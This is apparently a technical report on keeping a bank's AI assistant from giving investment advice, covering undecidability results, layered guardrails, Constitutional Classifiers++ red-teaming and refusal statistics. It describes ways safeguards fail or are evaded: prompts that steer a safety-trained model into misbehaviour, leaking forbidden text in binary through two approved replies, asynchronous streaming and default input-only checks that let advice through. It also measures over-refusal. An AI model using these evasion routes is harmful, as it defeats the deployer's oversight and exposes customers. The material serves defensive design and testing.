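P₋ produces the unwanted behaviour, P₊ does not, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has seen any prompt. If the prompt contains sentences that are more typical of P₋ than of P₊, they act like evidence that the text comes from P₋ and increase its weight. After enough of them, the model behaves almost entirely like P₋. The theorem guarantees that some prompt of the following length, counted in sentences, is enough:

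(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

Here β measures how clearly each sentence distinguishes the two sources, and ε is the largest shortfall from P₋'s full misbehaviour that the attacker will accept.

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences. Making the behaviour 1,000 times rarer would add at most about one and a half sentences.

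They tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model. They trained a copy of it to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with sentences the copy had written. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences. An opening instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. In their theory, an attacker also needs more text in a conversation than in a single prompt, because the model's early refusals become part of the text and make further refusals more likely.

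The theorem applies only if P₋ keeps producing the unwanted behaviour after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. Wolf and colleagues omit these conditions when they summarise the result as covering any behaviour that has some probability of occurring. A language model gives every string some probability, but that does not establish either condition. The experiment could not check them directly, because nobody knows how to extract the two sources from a real model, and the disagreeable copy was only a stand-in. The theorem also does not account for filters on the answers, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts could give some protection.

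The logarithmic relationship is the more useful result for the bank. If the developer reports that further training has made unprompted advice 1,000 times rarer, the bank should not conclude that the advice has become 1,000 times harder to obtain deliberately.

### A guarantee relative to a judge

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can determine, for every possible AI system, whether all its outputs will be acceptable. They reply that a company can build a particular system whose outputs are guaranteed to be acceptable, without having to check every possible system.

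Melo and colleagues start from the fact that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations and therefore always finishes. If its input is also limited to L binary digits, a tester could in principle try all 2^L inputs. This is hopeless in practice, since even a message of 100 characters, at eight binary digits each, has 2^800 possible versions, a number with 241 digits. They therefore suggest checking each output as it is produced. A program called the judge function tests the output, and if the output fails, the system substitutes a fixed answer that is known to pass. The user then never receives an output that fails the judge function's test, whatever the model does. The check takes extra computing time, and some useful answers are lost.

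The argument is correct, and it fits the theorem of Amer and colleagues. A judge function that always finishes with a verdict defines a decidable policy, and a filter that runs it enforces that policy exactly. But the lawyers asked for a guarantee that no customer will receive advice, and the bank could guarantee only that no customer will receive an answer that its software classifies as advice. In Google's study of its medical assistant, the software that checked for advice agreed with the human reference on about 96% of turns, and an exact guarantee based on that software would carry over all its mistakes. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge function.

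A system that calls the model repeatedly can also lose the guarantee. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent built this way may never finish, and that approving each output separately does not mean approving what the agent does as a whole. The paper proposes a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps, but this does not help with advice that the assistant spreads over several replies, each of which the judge function would approve.

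### Rules the bank can enforce exactly

A company can guarantee that certain phrasings will never appear. Amer and colleagues include both fixed phrases and patterns, such as one word without another directly after it. Software can check for these by reading the answer once from start to finish. However, the rule covers only wording. If the bank banned "I recommend" and "you should buy", the filter would stop "I recommend reporting a stolen card immediately" but let through "In your position I would move the savings".

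Approved scripts, as in Bank of America's Erica, give a stronger guarantee. Glukhov and colleagues describe a more flexible version, in which approved templates contain gaps for details such as a name or a date. The bank could use ordinary software to fill the gaps from its own records, as in "Your transfer of [amount] will arrive on [date]". The main drawback, as with Erica, is that the system can't properly answer questions that nobody foresaw.

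Scripts also need careful checking. "Yes" contains no advice on its own, but it does if the customer has just asked whether to buy the Cautious Fund. The lawyers would have to remove such replies or check them against every question that could trigger them. Glukhov and colleagues warn that checking all combinations of inputs and outputs could take an unreasonable amount of work. They also show that two approved replies are enough to leak a forbidden text if a sufficiently capable language model chooses between them and follows the user's instructions. The user asks the model to encode the text in binary, then send one reply for each 1 and the other for each 0. Simple software that only matches questions to topics would not follow such a request.

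A filter that blocks every answer lets no prohibited advice through, but it leaves no usable assistant. A filter that blocks only answers about investments is not exact, because it must first decide which answers are about investments. For example, a customer who asks whether to pay off her mortgage or "put the money to work" may or may not be asking about investments.

The last kind of exact rule concerns actions. No algorithm can always predict from a program's code whether it will place a trade, but a monitor can wait until the program is about to place one and stop it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact, preventing every forbidden action without stopping any program that has not attempted one. The forbidden actions must be listed precisely, and the monitor must be able to detect and block every action. The bank could meet these conditions by giving the assistant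 only one route to the trading system and having ordinary software refuse every order sent through it. If the assistant could also email the bank's brokers, the monitor would have to cover those emails too.

However, the rule covers only the listed actions, and giving advice is not one of them. Even if a monitor enforces the rule perfectly, a customer can read "I would move the savings" and place the trade herself in the bank's app. Amer and colleagues consider a monitor that must stop the delivery of a forbidden text, and show that it faces the same problem as any other filter because it must first classify the text.

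For rules that depend on meaning or effect, the remaining option is to set a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated adversary, as Amer and colleagues recommend. The adversary needs separate treatment because a low average error rate does not limit the losses from people who choose their prompts to cause failures. The rule should also specify which errors it tolerates and who reviews the cases that go wrong. Amer and colleagues present this as a policy recommendation, since the theorems cannot determine which errors a bank should accept. They also want anyone who gives such an assurance to separate what has been proved from what has only been measured, and to count the harm from withholding answers, such as a warning that a customer needed.

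Under this approach, the bank's lawyers could keep the word "never" for trades, because the trading system can enforce it. For advice, they would need one limit for ordinary customers and another for testers who deliberately try to obtain it in a stated number of attempts.

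## How the layers of protection work and how they fail

Suppose the 61-year-old customer with £40,000 in savings asks the bank's assistant, "Should I invest it?" A *topic classifier*, a model that scores how likely a text is to be about a given subject, checks her message. The language model then writes an answer, guided by the bank's instructions and its own training, and an output filter checks that answer. If either check blocks the text, the customer gets a fixed reply or is transferred to a member of staff.

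| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | The customer's message | A score, which leads to a pass or a block | Misses a question that never mentions investing, or blocks one that only mentions it |
| System instructions | The bank's rules, placed before the conversation | An answer that usually follows them | The model overlooks one rule among many |
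| Trained refusal | The instructions and the conversation | A refusal or an answer | The developer trained the model on a different idea of what to refuse |
| Output filter | The answer, ideally with the conversation | The answer, a rewritten answer or a block | Judges the answer without the question, or too late |
| Fallback | A blocked message or answer | A fixed reply or a handover to staff | Does not help the customer, or passes her to someone who gives the advice |

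### Checking the question

The classifier's score usually runs from 0 to 1, and the software blocks any message that scores above a chosen *cut-off*. Some classifiers are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe" as their verdict. *TWGuard* (2026) explains that engineers can still get a score from these by taking the probability the model assigns to that first word.

Companies can rent such a classifier from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a page in the AWS documentation, uses a bank as its example. The company renting the classifier names a topic, such as "Investment Advice", writes a short definition, and can add up to five sample phrases, such as "Should I invest in gold?" The definition can have up to 200 characters in the Classic version and 1,000 in the Standard version, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails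 policies*.

AWS's sample definition covers inquiries about investing as well as recommendations, so a bank that copied it could block most questions about investments, even requests for general information. The bank would have to describe the forbidden advice directly, because AWS tells companies not to write exceptions such as "except general information" into a definition. Even 1,000 characters leave little room for the worked examples that help human reviewers agree.

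The classifier can also miss the question. "My aunt died and I don't know what to do with what she left me" invites investment advice without mentioning investments. "And at my age?" can't be understood without the earlier messages. The Classic version also supports only English, French and Spanish. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced the Standard version, which supports up to 60 languages and handles typing errors better.

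### Instructions and training

If the message passes, the software sends it to the model together with the bank's system instructions (the system prompt). One instruction might be "Explain investments in general terms, but never recommend one to a customer." No separate program enforces it. As Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out, models learn in training to give system instructions priority over users' messages, so they can fail to do this, just as they can fail at anything else they have learned.

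Mu and colleagues took 14 sets of instructions from real chatbots, edited them, and wrote 239 test cases by hand. In some cases the user asked for something the instructions prohibited, but none used tricks designed to defeat a language model. GPT-4o handled 65.3% of the cases correctly, and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, handled 83.3%. In another test, based on a text adventure game, they gave models between one and 20 simple rules of the form "if this happens, write that". Performance fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The real instructions they collected contained 5.1 rules on average. A bank's might well contain more, because they also have to cover fraud, complaints and customers in distress.

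Those models are now old, but newer ones still have difficulty following an organisation's rules. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested nine newer models on situations where several of an organisation's rules apply at once. The best model got 15.9% of them wrong and the worst 49.3%. Three chatbots that cities had already opened to the public gave wrong responses in 44 of 90 tests. The researchers selected these tests to expose mistakes, so ordinary users probably encounter them less often.

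Longer instructions may not help much. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) added safety instructions to the system prompts of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro changed by less than half a point, and GPT-5.2 Pro's went down. The paper suggests that capable models already behave as such instructions require. The bank's rule is different, because there is no reason for a model to withhold investment advice unless it is told to. One clear instruction might therefore help a great deal, though adding ten more paragraphs on the same subject might help very little.

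Trained refusal is harder to separate from the instructions, because the same model applies both as it writes. The developer has trained the model to decline some requests whatever the deployer says, but the developer's standard may be looser than the bank's. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons accepts financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer. A model trained to that standard might tell the customer to buy an index fund and add a disclaimer, but the bank cannot rely on that disclaimer under the FCA's guidance.

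Some deployers can also train the model to follow instructions more reliably. Mu and colleagues trained the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of assistants following their instructions, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its pass rate on the hand-written cases rose from 47.3% to 66.9%, but it still failed about a third of them.

### Checking the answer

The output filter has an advantage over the topic classifier because it can examine the model's answer. It has to process the question as well, since even "yes" can be advice, depending on what the user asked. The filter can block the answer or rewrite it, as the guardrail agent in Google's medical assistant does.

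Most assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the bank must choose between speed and safety. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the default, the software holds back each piece of text until the filter has scanned it, which delays the answer. In asynchronous mode, the customer sees each piece immediately, and the filter stops the rest of the answer once it finds a problem. The customer could read "In your position I would move the savings" before the filter cut off the next sentence. The bank should count this as an escape because the advice reached the customer, even though the filter's log would record a block.

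Other settings can disable the check without anybody noticing. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes software that passes text between a company's application, its language model and AWS's filter. By default the software checks only inputs, so a bank that never changed the setting would have no output filter. AWS's filter also skips the reasoning that some models write before their answer, so if the bank's app displayed that reasoning, a customer could read an unchecked recommendation.

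### After a block

When AWS's filter blocks a question or an answer, the customer sees a message that the bank wrote in advance. The bank's lawyers can approve this message, but it is the same whatever the customer asked. If her question about closing a savings account triggered the filter by mistake, she would learn only that the assistant can't discuss investments. She might then rephrase the question, and the model could respond with advice that the filter misses.

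A member of staff can deal with the actual question but has to follow the same rule, and the clinicians in Google's study sometimes broke their own rule. The bank could send these customers to qualified advisers if it has enough of them.

### Where to set the cut-off

With a low cut-off, the filter blocks anything that looks slightly like advice. Raising the cut-off reduces false blocks but lets more real advice through. Suppose the bank's engineers choose a cut-off at which the output filter catches 95% of the 1,000 monthly conversations that contain advice and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other 999,000. The table compares this setting with a lower and a higher cut-off for the same filter.

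| Cut-off | Advice caught | Other conversations wrongly blocked | Escapes | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 2% | 10 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| **Chosen** | **95%** | **0.5%** | **50** | **4,995** | **16%** |
| High | 85% | 0.1% | 150 | 999 | 46% |

At the chosen cut-off, the filter makes 950 correct blocks and 4,995 false ones, so 84% of its blocks are mistakes. Most are mistakes because advice is rare. Before filtering, the odds that a conversation contains advice are 1 to 999. The filter is 190 times as likely to block a conversation with advice as one without (95% divided by 0.5%), so the odds that a blocked conversation contains advice are 190 to 999, a probability of about 16%. If the bank sent every blocked conversation to its staff, they would receive about 200 a day, and the assistant would have given advice in only about 32 of them.

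Filters in other fields have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on finding invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were invented, only 4.0% of the references GPT-5.1 flagged would be invented. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more invented references but raised far fewer false alarms, so 9.3% of its flags would be correct.

The 0.5% is also an average over very different conversations. A filter for investment advice will rarely block an answer about a lost card, so most false blocks will probably affect the 19,000 customers who ask about investments and would have received only information. If all 4,995 false blocks affected this group, the filter would block 26% of their conversations. The bank should therefore report false blocks for this group separately, as it does with escapes.

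The bank has to find the right cut-off for its classifier's scores by trying several on its own conversations. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) report in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* that typical cut-offs for their classifier lie between 0.4 and 0.6, but another classifier might score the same texts quite differently. AWS offers a mode that detects a topic without blocking it, which would let the bank count false blocks before customers experience any.

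### Ready-made and specialised filters

A better filter can reduce both kinds of error, but the bank should not assume that a ready-made one will detect investment advice. Gehrmann and colleagues, who work mainly at the financial information company Bloomberg, tested this. They began with a list of 14 kinds of risk for financial firms, including disclosure of confidential information, market abuse and offensive language. Their category for advice, "Financial Services Impartiality", covers whether to buy, sell or hold an investment, as well as rankings, price forecasts and suggested brokers. This category is wider than the bank's rule because it includes answers that aren't tailored to anyone.

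The test data came from four red-teaming events, exercises in which people try to make a system misbehave. Participants questioned several financial question-answering systems, producing 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the inputs and 772 of the outputs as violations. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should flag.

The researchers ran four open guardrail models, first with their standard instructions and then with expanded instructions that described the new taxonomy. With the standard instructions, the models caught 7% to 22% of the violating inputs and 1% to 12% of the violating outputs. The next table covers the 930 inputs in the advice category and counts an input as caught if the guardrail flagged it for any reason.

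| Guardrail | Advice inputs caught, standard instructions | Advice inputs caught, expanded instructions | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged, expanded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 32% | 35% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 5% | 16% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 73% | 32.8% |

Almost every version missed the question "Should I buy SPY today?", which refers to a large American index fund. ShieldGemma with expanded instructions caught most of the advice questions, but it flagged nearly a third of the ordinary ones too. At that rate, the bank would block about 328,000 harmless conversations a month.

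Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that the guardrails stayed tied to the categories they were trained on, so describing new ones had little effect. The models tested are now old, and red-teamers probably ask trickier questions than most customers do. Even so, the bank should test any guardrail against the bank's own definition of advice before relying on it, whatever accuracy the vendor reports.

Filters built for one purpose do much better, at least on their makers' own tests. Chua and colleagues, working with Singapore's Government Technology Agency, built classifiers to detect messages unrelated to a chatbot's purpose, such as a request for computer code sent to a healthcare assistant. They had no data from real users, so they used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system instructions and user messages, and trained small classifiers on some of them. On 17,201 pairs held back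 for testing, the best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. On three outside collections of harmful requests, the same classifier caught between 74% and 83%.

This approach would help the bank keep its assistant from writing poems or computer code, but it would do less to prevent investment advice, because questions about investing are relevant to a bank.

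*JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes a classifier built specifically for banking and trained partly on messages to chatbots at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It sorts messages into six categories, such as ordinary banking, complaints and signs that a customer is vulnerable. On 2,175 test messages it reached an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which received only a written description of the categories, scored between 0.54 and 0.61. The test favoured the specialised classifier, because its training messages came from the same mix of sources as the test messages.

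Specialised training can reduce both false alarms and missed violations. In a test for *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), an untuned guard wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions about compliance, because sensitive words kept its risk score high even when the user was only asking for information. It also missed 57 of 369 real violations. A version trained for the task wrongly flagged one harmless question and missed 6 violations. The bank needs a guard that can likewise distinguish "what is a bond?" from "should I buy this bond?".

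### When the layers fail together

The bank's figure of 50 escapes assumes that the filter catches 95% of the answers that this model, under these instructions, gets wrong. An engineer is more likely to have measured the 95% on a convenient test set, such as examples of advice written by staff. What the bank needs is the filter's chance of missing an answer *given that* the model has already failed:

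P(escape) = P(model gives advice) × P(filter misses it | model gives advice).

These two failures are often correlated. Staff who write examples of advice will produce many flat recommendations, such as "Buy the Cautious Fund", but the model's instructions and training already prevent most of those. The advice it still gives will more often be indirect, like "customers like you tend to choose the Cautious Fund", which is also hard for the filter to detect. Suppose the filter catches only 80% of the answers the model actually gets wrong. Then 200 escape each month instead of 50, which raises the escape rate from 0.25% to 1% of the 20,000 conversations that invite advice. The number of false blocks stays at 4,995.

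A second filter also helps less when its mistakes are correlated with those of the first. If two filters each miss 50 of the 1,000 answers and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same answer 2.5 times a month on average. If they miss exactly the same answers, the second filter will prevent no escapes and will probably add false blocks. The real figure lies in between, and the bank can find it only by running both filters on the same answers. Overlap is likely when the filters started from the same language model or were trained on the same examples. Google's medical assistant had this weakness because its guardrail agent ran on the same model as the agent it checked.

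In *GuardianAgentBench*, a separate guardrail turned only 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It may have caught bad steps in more than 30 scenarios, because an agent can still fail its task after a guardrail has stopped a bad step. But the result shows that a guardrail that rarely interferes with correct work may still leave most failures in place.

### A filter against weapons information

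*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), describes a system that addresses several of these problems. It uses filters to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters learn from artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about this subject. The bank's engineers could borrow some of the methods, although the filters were not designed to stop commercial advice.

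The previous version used one classifier for the user's message and another that examined the answer alone. Some answers look harmless until one reads the question, so the researchers replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*. It checks the message, then checks the message and answer together as the model writes the answer. This used about 50% more computing power than the previous version.

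To reduce computation, the researchers arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the second, which is more accurate but needs more computation. The first classifier cannot block an exchange itself, so the researchers could set a low cut-off for flagging exchanges without annoying many users.

In the final version, the cheap classifier is a *linear probe*. As a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each of these by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activations. To stop one odd token from triggering a false alarm, the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. If the average is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5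 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A probe and a separate classifier are also less likely to miss the same attacks than two separate classifiers are. In a comparison on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe and a separate classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of separate classifiers. This is probably because the probe uses different evidence, drawing on the protected model's own activations instead of processing the text afresh.

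Cunningham and colleagues then ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system normally records its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. That figure includes correct refusals, so the false-block rate was at most 0.05%.

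They also paid red-teamers to look for a single method of getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers scoring at least half as well as those of an unprotected model.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (previous version = 100) |
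|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing costs is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.010 to 0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the previous version and 0.001 to 0.032 for the exchange classifier, so the two overlap almost completely. If both systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. The final system's interval, 0.0001 to 0.028, also overlaps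 with the previous version's.

Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the previous version, a difference this favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. But that calculation assumes independent queries, and red-team queries are not really independent, since one person may spend days refining a single idea. The protected model, the forbidden questions and the payments to red-teamers also changed between tests.

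In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody in the final test found a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody found such a method against the two-stage cascade either, until experts outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The comparison of refusal rates also needs care. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. In their own tests, however, the previous version's rate was only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

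The bank could also use a cascade, in which a small classifier selects conversations that might concern investments and a stronger model reads each one in full to decide whether the assistant gave advice. Conversations about lost cards would rarely reach the stronger model, which would prevent many false blocks. However, any advice that the small classifier missed would never reach the stronger model either. If the small classifier passed on 98% of the conversations containing advice and the stronger model caught 97% of those, the cascade would catch about 95% overall.

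The probe would be harder to copy because it needs the model's activations. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text, so the developer would have to build the probe or give the bank access to the activations. The bank also shouldn't expect a refusal rate as low as 0.05%, because few people ask a chatbot about anything close to weapons production, whereas 19,000 of the bank's customers ask questions each month that invite investment advice and would receive a permitted answer.

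## Measuring escapes in ordinary use

The bank expects 50 escapes a month if its filter catches 95% of the advice the model gives, and 200 if it catches only 80%. To find out which figure is closer, the engineers have to ask the complete assistant questions, with its instructions and filter in place, and check what would reach the customer.

A *refusal test* is a set of prompts used to measure whether a system declines the questions it should and answers the ones it may. It helps engineers find weak spots and compare versions. But somebody chose the prompts, so the share that fail is not an estimate of the share of customers who would receive advice. To estimate that, the bank also needs a random sample of the questions customers ask.

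### Building a refusal test

A good refusal test contains pairs of similar questions that call for different treatment. For *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 300 sets of rules for company chatbots. For each set they produced five questions that the rules allowed, then changed each question as little as possible so that the rules prohibited it. The bank might pair "What does the Cautious Fund invest in?" with "Is the Cautious Fund right for me?" An assistant that refuses to discuss the fund at all will fail on the first question and pass on the second.

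The permitted questions should include some that only look risky. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two public collections of this kind: XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000. XSTest showed that many false refusals happen because a model reacts to particular words. OR-Bench's software for spotting refusals works only in English, so the researchers built French and German keyword lists from models' responses in those languages instead of translating the English list.

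Customers also ask about several things at once. A widow might report her husband's death, ask how to get into his account, and ask whether to keep the shares he left. *Beyond Single-Policy* examined 1,000 real chatbot cases and found that 47.6% involved more than one of the organisation's rules. Five of the models that often failed when several rules applied at once made errors on only 2.4% to 4.2% of questions testing the same rules one at a time. A bank that tests each rule separately could therefore give an excellent score to a chatbot that often fails when a customer's question involves several rules.

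The judge needs a description of a correct answer, because checking for a refusal is not enough. For most questions that invite advice, the bank does not want a flat refusal, since the assistant may still explain how investments work. An answer can also open with a refusal and then give the advice anyway. *Beyond Single-Policy* attaches a short note to each question, listing what the answer must include and avoid. A model acting as judge found 69.6% of the errors that people had found when it was given these notes, and 26.1% when it was given the organisation's full rules instead.

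Some tests should run over several turns. In the simpler of their multi-turn tests, Varshney and colleagues asked two to four permitted questions before the prohibited one. GPT-4o did no worse than when it received the prohibited question alone, but the failure rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 3.9% to 7.9%.

Finally, engineers should ask each question more than once, because the answers vary. Larsen found that a single answer matched the verdict from the majority of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers did so for 95%. Engineers need more answers to estimate how often a particular prompt fails. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that such estimates stabilise after about 20 to 50 answers.

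Repeating questions does not replace asking different ones, though. Suppose the bank collects 1,200 answers by asking 60 questions 20 times each. If each question either always or never produces advice, the bank learns no more than it would from 60 answers, one to each question.

### Published results

Developers publish refusal results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model twice, once through the programming interface (API) with no system instructions and once with the instructions it uses on its website, claude.ai.

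| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

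For Fable 5.1, the website's instructions cut the failure rate on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, but also caused a few extra refusals. A deployer would learn little from the API figures alone about how the model behaves under the deployer's own instructions.

The figures also depend on strict grading. In one case, the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic counts many such answers as failures, even when they discourage drug use, because it wants to see a wide range of possible problems. It also ran these tests without the filters and monitoring it adds in production, so the results cover only the model and its instructions.

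In child safety tests through the API, Fable 5.1 handled 99.90% of single harmful requests safely, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn figure was 100% with the website's instructions. In these conversations, another model played a user with a persona, goals and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts, and it pushed harder than most bank customers would.

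None of this is much evidence about investment advice. Varshney and colleagues came closer to the bank's problem by testing rules that companies might set for themselves, although the models they tested are now old. Without the company's rules in its system instructions, GPT-4o clearly broke them in 9.6% of its answers to prohibited questions. With the rules, it did so in 0.2%. That would meet a target of 0.25%, but the rate is 1.2% if borderline violations count. The questions also asked outright for what the rules prohibited, which the bank's customers often won't do.

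### What a clean test shows

Suppose the bank draws 1,200 advice-seeking conversations at random, runs them through the assistant, and finds no escapes. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

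With no escapes in 1,200 tests, the upper bound on the escape rate is 3/1,200, or 0.25%. At any higher rate, fewer than one in 20 sets of 1,200 tests would contain no escapes. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.25% of its advice-seeking conversations contain an escape, or at most 50 a month.

If any escapes occur in the test, the bank can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest escape rate at which the test would still produce this few escapes or fewer at least 5% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a proof that a bound of this kind holds with the stated confidence.

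| Escapes found in 1,200 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Escapes a month at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.25% | 50 |
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.39% | about 80 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.65% | about 130 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 0.98% | about 200 |

An assistant with a true escape rate of 0.25% will produce an average of three escapes in 1,200 tests. If the bank observes three, the measured rate will match the rate it hoped for, but the bank will be able to rule out only rates above about 0.65%.

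A run of 1,200 tests is therefore hard to pass, even for a good assistant. One with half the permitted rate, 25 escapes a month, has only a 22% chance of completing it with no escapes. With 10,000 tests, the bank could accept up to 16 escapes and still show a rate below 0.25%, and the same assistant would pass about 87% of the time. The larger test is much fairer to a good system, if the bank can afford it.

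The bank also has to find the conversations that invite investment advice, which are only one in 50. A random sample would need about 60,000 conversations to include 1,200 of them, and the rest would be about lost cards and similar matters. Sorting conversations by topic first saves most of this work, but the measurement then leaves out any advice-seeking question that the sorting misses, such as the one about the aunt's inheritance.

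*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out two conditions besides an adequate number of tests: the questions must resemble those the system will receive in use, and success on them must carry over to questions outside the test. Engineers can easily violate the second condition. If they find three escapes, adjust the filter to catch those three wordings and run the same 1,200 questions again, a clean result shows only that the adjustment worked, so they need to test with new questions.

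### Why testing cannot establish "never"

A bound of 0.25% still allows 600 escapes a year. The lawyers who asked for "never" might settle for a 95% chance of getting through a year without one. The assistant has 240,000 advice-seeking conversations a year, so the rate *p* would have to satisfy

1 − (1 − *p*)^240,000 = 0.05,

which gives a rate of about 2 in 10 million. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, the bank would need about 14 million clean tests. That is as many advice-seeking conversations as the assistant would have in 58 years, and a single escape among them would spoil the result. Even then, the lawyers would have a small probability and not an absolute prohibition.

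Kaur shows that a clean result means little when failures are this rare. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or half that, and it passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known public set of harmful requests. A clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it barely helps to decide between the two. Kaur does not dismiss such tests, which are more informative about common failures. Passing 299 prompts is enough to be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, and AdvBench has well over that number.

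One confirmed escape, by contrast, is enough to disprove "never". The lawyers' rule is therefore easy to refute by testing and impossible to confirm.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the calculations have assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. Two numbers describe a real one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of escapes that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of permitted answers that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports mixes real escapes with false alarms:

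observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The formula, named after Rogan and Gladen, dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it when a language model acts as the judge, and estimating both numbers from answers that people have labelled.

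Suppose the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and flags 1.2% of the answers. The true rate is then (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.22%. In 10,000 answers, the judge flags 120, of which about 100 are false alarms and 20 are real escapes, and it misses two more escapes. Without the correction, the bank would report more than five times the true number of escapes.

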